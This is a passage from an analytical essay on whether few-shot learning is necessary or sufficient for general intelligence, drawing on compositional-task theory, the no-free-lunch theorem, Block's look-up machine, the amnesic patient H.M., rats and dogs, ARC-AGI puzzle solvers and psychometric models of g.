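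### More tasks than training can cover

Suppose every office task is a chain of five steps, and each step is one of 50 basic operations, such as sorting a table or converting a currency. There are 50⁵, or 312.5 million, possible chains. If a system needed 1,000 examples of each, it would need about 300 billion examples. One person writing an example a minute without a break would take almost 600,000 years, and adding a sixth step would multiply that time by 50.

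The obvious objection is that nobody has to train a system on every chain. It could learn the 50 operations and recombine them. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, worked out how many training tasks this takes. With $D$ operations and $T$ steps there are $D^T$ tasks, and they proved that a suitable learner can handle all of them, with high probability, after training on a random selection of $n$ tasks, where

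$$n \ge D \ln(100\,D\,T)$$

For 50 operations and five steps, $n$ is about 507. It is this small because the learner only has to see each operation at each of the five positions, 250 combinations in all. A random chain has a one in 50 chance of containing any particular combination. After 507 chains, the chance that a given combination has never appeared is below one in 25,000, and the chance that any of the 250 is missing is below 1 per cent.

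The 507 training tasks are not a full count of the data needed, because the proof allows unlimited examples of each one. The learner also needs demonstrations of a new chain to find out which five operations it uses. The theorem guarantees success with $2\ln(100\,T\,n)/c^2$ demonstrations, where $c$ measures how easily the examples tell two operations apart. If any two operations always give different results, $c$ is 1 and about 25 demonstrations are enough. If they differ on only half of the inputs, $c$ is 0.5 and the number rises to about 100.

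A small network of the type used in language models came close to this in practice. Its inputs were 15-digit strings of zeros and ones, each labelled by whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions was odd. With seven hidden positions, there are 6,435 such rules. After training on about 122 of them, the network could work out the other 6,300 or so from examples in its input, with more than 95 per cent accuracy. It succeeded only because it wrote out the intermediate steps. On an easier version with two hidden positions, networks that gave the answer directly did little better than guessing, however many rules they had trained on.

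Recombination therefore removes the need for 3 × 10¹¹ examples, but only through transfer. The system applies familiar operations in a chain it has not seen before, and identifies that chain from a few dozen demonstrations. Someone who rejects the premise on these grounds has therefore accepted the argument's conclusion that few-shot learning is necessary.

Recombining familiar parts also has limits. In another experiment, Abedsoltan and colleagues used strings of ten digits with three hidden positions, and left out of training every rule whose second hidden position was the fifth digit. On those rules the network scored 45.6 per cent, no better than chance. When they left out only the rules that used the fourth and sixth digits together, it scored 96.2 per cent. The network could combine familiar parts in new ways, but it failed when a part appeared in a place where it had never appeared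 during training. A programming language released last week may well contain such parts.

A better objection is that demand is uneven. Most of the 312.5 million chains may be combinations that nobody ever asks for. If 100,000 of them made up 95 per cent of the work, a developer would need 100 million examples to cover that share. That is a lot but not absurd, since AI companies already buy practice tasks in bulk. Most possible skills may be worthless, even if, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, there are effectively unlimited skills and even testing them one at a time would be a Sisyphean job. The standard in OpenAI's charter is only "most" economically valuable work, and a system trained on the common tasks might meet it for as long as those tasks stayed the same. The premise is stronger if a system must match the full range of what people can do.

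### When the system could get more examples

Goldfeder and colleagues observe that large, reliably labelled datasets are often unavailable outside curated benchmarks. A tax rule may take effect on Monday, with the first returns due on Friday. Doctors have to treat the first patients with a new disease before they have data from many cases.

A system might get around the shortage of examples by producing its own. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that AI systems can surpass people through self-play or large-scale simulation, without human examples to imitate. A chess program given only the rules can play itself as often as its hardware allows.

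Simulation works for chess because the rules are complete and known, but no one has complete rules for how a new disease behaves. To simulate ten thousand patients, a system would first have to work out the disease's behaviour from the early cases, and any mistakes would carry over into the simulated patients. In this case, simulation is a way of doing few-shot learning rather than a replacement for it. Goldfeder and colleagues seem to agree, since they describe an internal world model, which lets a system simulate and plan, as the hallmark of adapting from few examples or none.

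The chess program does expose a gap in the argument, because it learns from rules and needs no examples. People often do the same. A clerk who has the text of the tax rule may be able to apply it correctly at once. The premises show only that a generally intelligent system must manage with little information about a new task, and that information could be an instruction instead of an example. The gap is fairly narrow because instructions are often vague or missing, and some things, such as how a colleague's handwriting differs from everyone else's, are hard to put into words. But it means few-shot learning is necessary only for some new tasks.

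Another option is to wait for more examples. A bank that meets a new type of fraud could collect 10,000 cases before acting, but it would lose money on each. Waiting brings no further examples of an event that happens only once. Yet one-off events, the usual illustration of why few-shot learning matters, fit the premise badly. A company that merges with its main rival has no earlier examples of that merger to learn from and will never need the lesson again. It has to reason from what it knows about other mergers, which is transfer without any examples of the task itself. The premise fits best where a task recurs and mistakes do serious harm from the start, as in the first weeks of an epidemic.

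### How a few examples can be enough

A handful of examples carries very little information. Three yes/no labels can form only eight patterns, and they cannot distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same pattern, so they can separate at most eight hypotheses. Identifying one of the 312.5 million office chains would take at least 29 yes/no answers.

A coloured grid carries more information than a yes or a no, but using grids as answers increases the number of possible rules by much more. Ten colours give 10,000 two-by-two grids. If a rule is any way of assigning an output grid to every input grid, there are 10<sup>40,000</sup> rules, and three demonstrations still leave 10<sup>39,988</sup>. A person who sees three demonstrations in which one cell's colour spreads over the whole grid ignores practically all of these.

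Priors make up the difference. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* points out that a teenager's thirty or so hours of driving practice come on top of years of earlier experience. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks whether driving, solving an ARC-AGI puzzle, settling into a new job and finding the trick to a hard mathematical problem are all the same skill. If people learn these things quickly mainly because of priors, they may not be, since knowing how cars and pedestrians move helps little in mathematics.

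The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, shows that every learner needs priors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is therefore wrong half the time, including one that always predicts the opposite of what happened before.

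The general theorem makes the same point about learning to label things. For yes/no labels, it can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim U}\big[L(A(S))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

$A$ is any learning algorithm, $S$ is the set of examples it trains on, and $L$ is its error on cases outside that set. The uniform distribution $U$ gives equal weight to every possible true labelling $f$. Averaged over all these labellings, every algorithm does as well as guessing.

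Giving every labelling equal weight amounts to assuming that the cases one has seen carry no information about the others, and so that learning is impossible. The result therefore doesn't show that all learning methods are equally good or that general learning is impossible, as people sometimes conclude. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to make this assumption about our world. They accept a weaker result, that any method using only data will fail in some situation where another method would succeed. Wolpert, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), relates an algorithm's performance to how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. A single very broad prior may be enough for many problems. Lattimore and Hutter, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), argue that a general bias towards simplicity lets an algorithm succeed on all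 problems that have structure, meaning that their data can be compressed.

Because of the theorem, the necessity argument cannot extend to every conceivable task. Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, rejects the notion of general intelligence because of such limits, and has called it "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepted that the theorem constrains any finite system but replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The necessity argument needs only the more modest notion of general intelligence, which covers the kinds of tasks people might meet.

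### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could converse sensibly for an hour without learning anything. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side always responds sensibly. Each time a visitor types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" despite its sensible answers, because the programmers thought of every remark beforehand.

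Block wanted to show that sensible responses are not enough for intelligence. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses a similar look-up table to argue against the definition that Chen and colleagues start from. Block's machine also looks like a counterexample to the claim that few-shot learning is necessary, since it converses well on every topic without learning anything.

But suppose a visitor teaches the machine an invented code with three examples and then asks it to encode a fourth word. That conversation is on the list, so the machine gives the right answer. Anyone who judges learning by results has to say that it learned the code. Someone who judges by mechanism will object that it only found a line in a table, but Block denies that the machine is intelligent on the same grounds. The machine is therefore a counterexample only for someone who judges intelligence by results and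 learning by mechanism. A company could reasonably do both if it cares only about getting the work done but means more by "learning" than looking up a line. For such a company, few-shot learning is not conceptually necessary for general intelligence.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes Block's reading and argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, the machine is a weaker counterexample because its performance is deficient.

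Block's argument does little to weaken the claim that few-shot learning is necessary in practice. He quotes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10<sup>1,500</sup> conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He allows that a smaller vocabulary and cleverer storage would shrink the list, but only postpone the combinatorial explosion. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. This is a fair answer to a claim about what "intelligence" means, but it gives engineers no way to build a general system that doesn't learn.

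### A learner that masters anything slowly

A more realistic system might master any task that people can, but need 10,000 examples for each one. It would count as generally intelligent under several definitions. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, "given sufficient time and information". Goldfeder and colleagues discuss objections from Hassabis and Elon Musk, who call the human brain general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

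Under Bakshi's test, a property is necessary only if a system without it would fail to meet the definition of general intelligence in some non-trivial class of domains. Few-shot learning is not conceptually necessary under Bakshi's own definition, because the slow learner will master any domain once it has its 10,000 examples. However, this definition favors slow learners because it doesn't count failures caused by insufficient information. If only 200 people in the world have a certain disease, for example, the slow learner never gets sufficient information about it.

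Employers and patients are less tolerant of slow learning. If an office carries out a new procedure 20 times a week, the slow learner needs almost ten years to master it, and the office will probably have replaced the procedure by then. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, suggests that Turing's notion of intelligence is best read as behaviour that suits the circumstances. Speed is presumably part of this, since a correct answer doesn't suit the circumstances if it arrives after the procedure has changed.

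Many copies of a software system can pool their experience in a way that people cannot. If 1,000 offices adopt the same procedure, they produce 10,000 examples in half a week, and every copy can then use what was learned from them. Slow learning is therefore a smaller handicap for widespread tasks, such as using a popular program, than for learning the habits of one workplace or family. Few-shot learning remains practically necessary for tasks that are both local and short-lived, but it is much less clear that a system needs it to acquire broad competence.

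### A man who could not keep new memories

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of the inner temporal lobes on both sides of the brain of a young man, known to researchers as H.M., to treat his severe epilepsy. His measured IQ stayed normal, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of facts and events. He could talk with a visitor and, soon after she left, not remember meeting her. He could still learn some skills. Over several days he got better at tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practising.

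An IQ test sets unfamiliar problems, and people have to grasp what each kind of problem asks for before they can solve it. H.M.'s normal scores suggest that he could still do this for as long as he kept the instructions in mind. He could still learn from few examples in the short-lived sense in which a language model learns from its input, so his case doesn't show that general intelligence is possible without few-shot learning. But most people would call H.M. generally intelligent, so they have to reject the stricter claim that general intelligence by definition requires people to keep what they learn.

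Lasting learning may still be necessary in other ways. H.M. was 27 when he had the operation and had learned normally until then, so his case doesn't show that a person could become generally intelligent without lasting learning. His normal IQ also doesn't show that he could do everything other people can. An IQ test takes an hour or two and doesn't measure whether someone can remember what they learned last week, which most jobs require.

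Some leading AI developers think that their systems have a similar weakness. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) reports that Hassabis lists continual learning, the ability to keep learning all the time instead of only when developers train a new version. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* quotes Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the company's Gemini models, expressing a similar view. He would probably have called today's models AGI seven years ago, but thinks that they still can't learn from experience. A reader on Daily Nous compares language models to patients with amnesia, and doubts that such a deficit rules out general intelligence. H.M.'s case supports that doubt, but it also supports the developers' view that the deficit matters in practice. A model that keeps nothing from one conversation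 to the next can be very capable today, but it needs stored notes or regular retraining to stay capable when its work changes.

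## Whether few-shot learning is sufficient

General intelligence may require few-shot learning and much else. If few-shot learning were sufficient, anything capable of it would be generally intelligent, so a single few-shot learner that plainly lacks general intelligence would refute the claim. Psychologists found such learners among animals long before engineers built any.

### Rats, quail and a dog

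In 1955 the psychologist John Garcia and two colleagues gave rats sweetened water while exposing them to radiation, which makes rats ill. After a single session, the rats avoided sweet water.

Garcia and Robert Koelling then tested which signals rats link to which kinds of harm. In an experiment published in 1966, rats drank flavoured water from a spout wired so that each lick set off a flash and a click. Garcia and Koelling then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a toxin, and gave others electric shocks. After a few such pairings, they offered the rats flavoured water without the flash and click, and plain water with them.

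The rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but went on drinking the water that flashed and clicked. The shocked rats did the opposite. They could taste the water and had learned to fear the flash and click, but they did not connect the taste with the shock. Species differ in which cues they connect with illness. In 1971 Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and quail blue, sour water once and then made them ill. The rats later avoided sour water but not blue water, while the quail, which find food by sight, avoided blue water even more than sour.

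One pairing can be enough if the rat already expects sickness to come from something it swallowed, because it then only has to learn which taste caused it. If the rat can tell a thousand tastes apart, that takes as much information as the answers to about ten yes/no questions. The expectation seems to be innate, since rats only a day old already link taste with illness more readily than with shock. Chollet's formula would therefore give the rat a low score. The rats are a counterexample to sufficiency only if few-shot learning means needing few examples, which is how most people use the term.

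Rico, a border collie, knew the names of about 200 toys and other objects. In *Science* in 2004, Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Julia Fischer reported testing him with the objects in a separate room, where his owner could not give him hints. He fetched the right one 37 times out of 40. The researchers then put one new object among seven familiar ones, and the owner asked for it by a name Rico had never heard. He brought the new object in seven of ten sessions, presumably by ruling out the objects whose names he knew. Four weeks later, with no practice in between, he picked out the new object by name in three of six tests.

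Six tests are not many, and a dog that hears an unfamiliar word might fetch the least familiar object without learning its name. In 2021 Claudia Fugazza and colleagues tested two other dogs with large vocabularies. Both could find a new toy by exclusion, but neither learned its name that way. They did learn names after hearing them four times while playing with the toy and their owner, but the memory tended to fade within an hour. So some dogs can learn names from a few examples, though perhaps not by Rico's method. But the dogs were quickly learning only which toy to fetch, while a toddler who learns words at that speed is also picking up verbs, jokes and the rules of games.

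### Programs that learn only grid puzzles

Several small programs learn ARC-AGI puzzles from the demonstrations and can do almost nothing else. Their abilities are easier to interpret than those of a rat or a dog because the engineers know what they built into the programs, while nobody knows exactly how much evolution built into the animals.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has had the least preparation. According to ARC Prize (2025), it starts every puzzle with a new network of 76,000 random weights and trains only on that puzzle. It searches for the shortest description of the whole puzzle. To do this, it adjusts the weights until the network reproduces the known grids, with a penalty for every bit of information needed. A description that captures the rule is shorter than one that lists every cell, and the rule also fills in the missing grid. This takes about 20 minutes per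 puzzle on a gaming graphics card. CompressARC solves 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in version 1 and about 4 per cent in version 2.

Liao and Gu built some priors into the network's structure, for example that a rule usually stays the same if you swap two colours. But CompressARC was not trained on any other puzzle, or on language or data about the physical world. Few systems come closer to learning from three examples alone, but it is obviously not generally intelligent.

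The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million weights, less than a hundred-thousandth as many as the language model Kimi K2. It trains on ARC puzzles, including the demonstration pairs from the puzzles it is tested on. To solve a puzzle, it starts with a draft grid and a scratchpad of numbers. The network updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds, which lets it correct earlier mistakes. It scores 45 per cent on version 1 of ARC and 8 per cent on version 2. Jolicoeur-Martineau also applied the method to Sudoku and mazes, but she had to train a separate network for each.

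In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program that evolves other programs without using neural networks. It keeps the candidates that describe a puzzle's demonstrations most compactly, varies them and repeats the process. Pattern-matchers based on core knowledge, such as counting and movement, guide the search. AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public evaluation set of version 2, equivalent to 16 of its 120 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. The method also works beyond gr, as a separate version finds differential equations in noisy measurements. Neither version could follow a written instruction or hold a conversation.

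These scores are low, and a program that fails most puzzles is arguably not a few-shot learner. Other narrow programs do much better. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated each puzzle as a picture to turn into another picture. Their model, trained only on ARC data, scored 60.4 per cent on version 1, close to the human average. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million weights that solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in that version. Training it from scratch and generating the answers took just over four hours on one graphics processor. On version 2, the network scored only about 17 per cent.

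The programs get help from the training puzzles. Vakde points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept a solver needs for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training set, so his small network had to recognise familiar concepts in new rules. This helps explain why the programs learn nothing except these puzzles. It is no reason to deny that they learn from few examples, because people do much the same when they apply what they learned about objects and shapes as small children.

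### The 2026 competition

Until 2026, defenders of the benchmark could say that no program had mastered version 2 under ARC Prize competition conditions. The best entry of 2025 scored 24.03 per cent on the private set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set a target of 85 per cent, and four teams passed it. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 per cent.

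The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), describes a system that works out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples, using open-source AI and no internet connection. The competition's limits rule out the largest models. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), a solver has twelve hours on four modest graphics processors for 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each.

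Nguyen and Trinh built two kinds of solver for the same conditions. The first was a model with 4 billion weights that outputs only grids and trains again on each puzzle's demonstrations before answering. Its best version averaged 33.06 per cent. The second kind used general language models that reason at length about the puzzle. After answering, the model also writes a short program for the rule and runs it on the demonstrations. If the program reproduces them, its output for the test grid can serve as the second attempt. The best solver of this kind scored 56.67 per cent.

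Nguyen and Trinh removed parts of that model to fit it into the available memory. Each layer of the network had 512 specialised blocks, called experts, and the model used only a few of them to process any one word. Nguyen and Trinh kept 296 per layer, chosen partly by which ones the model used on ARC puzzles, and made sure to include those it needed for writing programs. The general model became better at solving puzzles after losing experts that it may need for other tasks.

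The grid model's learning was narrow even among grid puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh trained it further on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles, which raised its average score from 28.96 to 31.72 per cent. When they added almost 96,000 puzzles with rules they had generated, it scored 28.61 per cent. Repeated runs typically differ by about two points, so the drop may be due to chance, but none of the versions trained on generated puzzles beat the one trained only on real puzzles.

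How much the winning entry counts against sufficiency depends on what it contains. If it includes a general language model, it may be able to do far more than puzzles, but that breadth would come from the model's earlier training on text, not from solving puzzles. If it contains only a puzzle solver, it is the strongest counterexample so far. Yi-Chia Chen's team also came second in the competition for interactive games. If the team used the same program for both, that program is broader than a grid solver; otherwise, the two results mostly show the team's versatility.

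### Whether a broader scope rescues the claim

People who consider few-shot learning the core of intelligence can answer that they meant learning across many domains. Chollet's definition averages over a scope of tasks, and a program that learns only grid puzzles would score close to zero over the range of tasks humans can learn. On this reading, the rats and the puzzle solvers are not counterexamples.

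This is what Chollet meant, but it makes the claim of sufficiency much less informative. If general intelligence means being able to learn the tasks people can learn, then a system that can learn all of those tasks from few examples is generally intelligent by definition. It meets that definition because of the range of tasks it can learn, and would still meet it if it needed many examples.

A more interesting claim is that a system that quickly learns grid puzzles, card games and filing systems might also learn languages and cookery quickly, because one underlying ability is responsible for all of them. That could be true of some learners but not others. Garcia's rats quickly learned to avoid a taste when it was followed by sickness, but not when it was followed by a shock. CompressARC's few-shot learning doesn't extend beyond grid puzzles.

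Anyone who infers general intelligence from a benchmark score relies on this stronger claim, because a benchmark can only sample tasks. The private set of version 2 has 120 puzzles. If they were a random sample of all such puzzles, a score of 91.25 per cent would suggest a true success rate of roughly 86 to 96 per cent. A million more puzzles from the same source would narrow that range to almost nothing, but they would not show whether the system could learn French. Finding that out would require tests in other domains or a good theory of how the system's abilities are connected.

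### How broad human learning is

Humans are the usual standard for how wide a range of tasks general intelligence must cover. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that this standard is itself narrow. Some people call humans general because an educated adult can do many things, such as plan, move about and understand a scene. Others do so because a person can specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues find both arguments circular, because they choose the relevant tasks by looking at what humans do and then call humans general for covering them.

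Goldfeder and colleagues think that evolution made people good at what survival required. Walking feels easier to us than chess, although chess is easier for computers. People cannot navigate by echoes at a high level, as bats do. We feel general, they write, "because we can't perceive our blind spots". If they are right, people can learn more things quickly than Garcia's rats could, but are also hopeless in some domains.

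Hassabis's reply, that the brain could learn anything computable, assumes enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

A row of 20 switches shows how both can be right. The switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, and a rule could assign yes or no to each one at random. Given the full table of answers, a person could copy it out at one answer per second in about 36 eight-hour days, and then look up any setting. In that sense, people can master every such rule, as Hassabis says. But no person or machine could work out the table from three examples, or even half a million, because knowing some of the answers doesn't help predict the rest. The generality Hassabis defends depends on having plenty of data, so it doesn't support the idea that few-shot learning makes people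 general.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument also has a weak point. They call Magnus Carlsen poor at chess because ordinary software beats him, but they also want to judge intelligence by how fast a system adapts. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind released in 2017, taught itself chess in 44 million games. If Carlsen had played 20 games a day for 30 years, he would have played 219,000, about one two-hundredth as many. He is a very fast learner if speed is measured in games, but AlphaZero needed only nine hours, so it is faster in time. Whether people count as specialised in this example therefore depends on whether games or hours are scarce.

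Whether people deserve the word "general" hardly matters to the question of sufficiency. If people set the standard, a system that learns as broadly as they do is broad enough. But an AI could learn quickly in as many domains as a person and still learn in different ones. It might need only a few examples to predict how a new molecule behaves, yet never learn to tell when a customer is joking. Such an AI would match people in breadth but fail any definition of general intelligence that lists human tasks.

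### What a broad learner could still lack

A system that could learn every task people can, from as few examples as people need, might still lack lasting memory, reliability, goals of its own or the ability to invent. If even better few-shot learning would supply one of these, it is a greater degree of the same ability, and otherwise it is separate from few-shot learning.

Memory is the clearest example of an ability separate from few-shot learning. Even if CompressARC learned every puzzle perfectly, it would carry nothing over to the next one. H.M. could grasp a new problem and forget it the same afternoon. Fast learning does make forgetting less of a problem, because a quick learner can relearn a task whenever it comes up, as long as the examples are still available. But if a clerk had 300 procedures, each explained by three 500-word examples, her notes would run to 450,000 words. Reading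 them all would take about 30 hours, so she would need an index and some idea of where to look. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place among the papers in the 2026 competition with a similar arrangement. They gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code.

Reliability overlaps with few-shot learning more than memory does. A better learner picks the wrong rule less often, and small improvements in reliability matter in long jobs. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will do so about 82 per cent of the time. But some mistakes have nothing to do with learning, as when schoolchildren who know long multiplication forget to carry a digit.

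Sometimes the examples also fit two sensible rules, and then even a perfect learner can only guess. A careful employee would notice this and ask. ARC-AGI allows two attempts at each grid, so a solver can submit both answers and get full credit without knowing which is right. An accountant can't do this with a tax return. Quite simple programs can notice the ambiguity. AlexNot, for example, produces a range of answers and estimates how likely each is. But knowing when to ask also requires some idea of how bad a mistake would be, which the demonstrations don't contain.

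A broad few-shot learner should be able to work out a goal that someone else has set, but deciding which goals are worth having is a different ability. ARC Prize (2026) describes its interactive games as rewarding, among other things, "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". However, the designers chose an objective for each game, and the player has to find out what it is. Working that out from a few clues is few-shot learning applied to goals instead of rules. Someone deciding whether to start a business or look after an ageing parent can't settle the question with examples of successful businesses, however many they see.

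It is less clear that general intelligence requires this second kind of choice. Most employees pursue goals that their employers set, and people don't think them less intelligent for it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "highly autonomous" systems, but a system could work for months without supervision towards a goal that somebody gave it. If that is autonomous enough, a system's inability to choose its ultimate goals doesn't show that few-shot learning is insufficient for general intelligence.

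Invention is the hardest of the four to classify. Case and Danger call a grid puzzle "science in miniature", because the solver observes, forms a theory and applies it. The solver has to find the rule unaided, which already takes some invention. However, the solver can immediately check a guess against the demonstrations, and the designers have made sure that a simple rule exists. An inventor may have no examples of what she is trying to make and no assurance that it is possible.

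In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. Less than a year later, according to Faisal, Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. There was no worked example of such a proof to imitate, but the problem had been stated precisely since 1859, and mathematicians can check a proof step by step. A system could be very good at answering questions of this sort and still never come up with one as important.

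Invention can also happen without few-shot learning. Evolution produced the eye by trying enormous numbers of variations and keeping the ones that worked. A search program can do something similar when its results are easy to test. Conversely, millions of people learn new games and gadgets in minutes but never invent anything significant. The two abilities probably share some components, such as forming guesses that go beyond the evidence, but improving one doesn't guarantee improving the other.

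How much these gaps matter depends on the definition of general intelligence. If it is the ability to learn, the imagined system has it, with or without a good memory. If it is the ability to do most paid work, the system would fail at any job that builds on what it learned last month, and at many where a single mistake has serious consequences. Engineers could add a store of notes and a checking routine, and the combination might well qualify, but the additions would then be part of what made it generally intelligent.

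### What a perfect score would prove

The ARC Prize foundation has never claimed that passing its benchmark, ARC-AGI, is sufficient for general intelligence. When OpenAI's o3 did well on version 1 in December 2024, Chollet wrote on the foundation's website that passing ARC-AGI is not the same as achieving AGI. He did not think o3 was AGI, partly because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Now that entrants have passed the target on version 2, the foundation is preparing a fourth version, which will test invention.

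Other statements sound bolder. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports the foundation's hopes for version 3. Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores, which were then below 1 per cent, would be real progress towards AGI. Even a test that sometimes gives false alarms can provide a useful warning, as long as people investigate further before concluding that AGI has arrived.

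Chollet's criterion for AGI is much stricter than any single score. He has written that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each new version of the benchmark is an attempt to find such tasks. Finding them shows that AGI has not arrived by this standard, but failing to find them is weaker evidence that it has, since the designers may have looked in the wrong place. They have mostly looked at short puzzles and games that a newcomer can finish in one sitting. These would not test whether an AI can remember in March what a client said in January, which may be easy for people and hard for AI.

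## Few-shot learning as one ability among several

Psychologists can test the same people on how quickly they learn puzzles and how well they remember what a client said two months earlier, then compare the scores. In more than a century of such comparisons, they have found that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, though the correlation is only partial.

### From correlations to abilities

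In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Tests of mental ability show the same pattern, and the correlations between them are almost always positive. A correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise in perfect step, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

The correlations below are invented but realistic. In a matrices test, people see a pattern of shapes and find the missing piece. In a number series test, they continue sequences such as 2, 6, 18.

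| | Matrices | Number series | Vocabulary | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Number series | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Vocabulary | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.65 |
| General knowledge | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce such a table. Suppose one factor affects all four tests. Each test's loading is its correlation with that factor, and if the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for matrices, 0.7 for number series, 0.6 for vocabulary and 0.5 for general knowledge reproduce five of the six correlations exactly (for matrices and number series, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). But they give 0.30 for vocabulary and general knowledge, where the table has 0.65. Something else must affect both of these tests, perhaps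 how much people have read. A real analysis fits all the correlations at once and allows for chance, but the reasoning is similar.

Spearman called the factor common to all the tests g, for "general". Researchers often report its strength as the share of the variation in scores that a single weighted total captures. In the table above, that share is about 61 per cent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives a typical range of 40 to 60 per cent for people. He also cites evidence that independently designed sets of tests yield almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and that g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

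Correlations that g leaves unexplained point to narrower abilities. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid reasoning, the ability to solve problems that stored knowledge does not answer, from crystallised knowledge, which consists of learned facts, vocabulary and procedures. His student John Horn added more abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a re-analysis of more than 460 sets of test results that arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, a handful of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

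Psychologists later merged these schemes into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. Besides fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge, its broad abilities include working memory, learning efficiency, visual and auditory processing, and speed. These abilities are related but change differently with age. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier than crystallised knowledge.

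### Where few-shot learning falls

Fluid reasoning is the CHC ability closest to few-shot learning, which CHC does not list as an ability of its own. Someone solving a matrices item infers a rule from a few shapes and applies it to find the missing one, much as in an ARC-AGI puzzle. But fluid reasoning also includes deduction from given premises, which involves no learning from examples. A person can also forget the rule in a matrices item as soon as they finish it.

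Learning efficiency is how readily someone stores new information so that it lasts. In a typical test, people have a few attempts to learn invented names for a dozen pictures. They have to remember the names but don't have to discover a rule. The border collie Rico needed a similar ability to learn the names of toys, though he also worked out which toy a new name meant by ruling out the ones he already knew.

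Working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, matters in both cases. Someone who has guessed a rule from the first demonstration of a grid puzzle must remember it while checking it against the second and third. A person with poor working memory may fail even though she can easily understand the rule, and might succeed with a pencil and paper.

The mix of abilities used in few-shot learning depends on the task. Working out a colleague's filing system takes mostly fluid reasoning, while remembering it next week takes mostly learning efficiency. A clerk might be good at the first and poor at the second. Anyone who calls a person or a machine a good few-shot learner therefore needs to specify the kind of task.

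### How close fluid reasoning comes to g

In 1984 the psychologist Jan-Eric Gustafsson analysed the scores of about 1,000 schoolchildren on a varied set of tests. He fitted a model with g at the top and found that one of the broad abilities, fluid reasoning, was so closely related to g that he could not tell them apart.

If that is right, a good test of fluid reasoning is about as good a test of human general ability as any single test can be, but it still leaves a lot out. Vocabulary has a loading of 0.6 in the table above, so g accounts for 0.6², or 36 per cent, of the variance in vocabulary scores. So someone who is excellent at finding rules may have an ordinary vocabulary.

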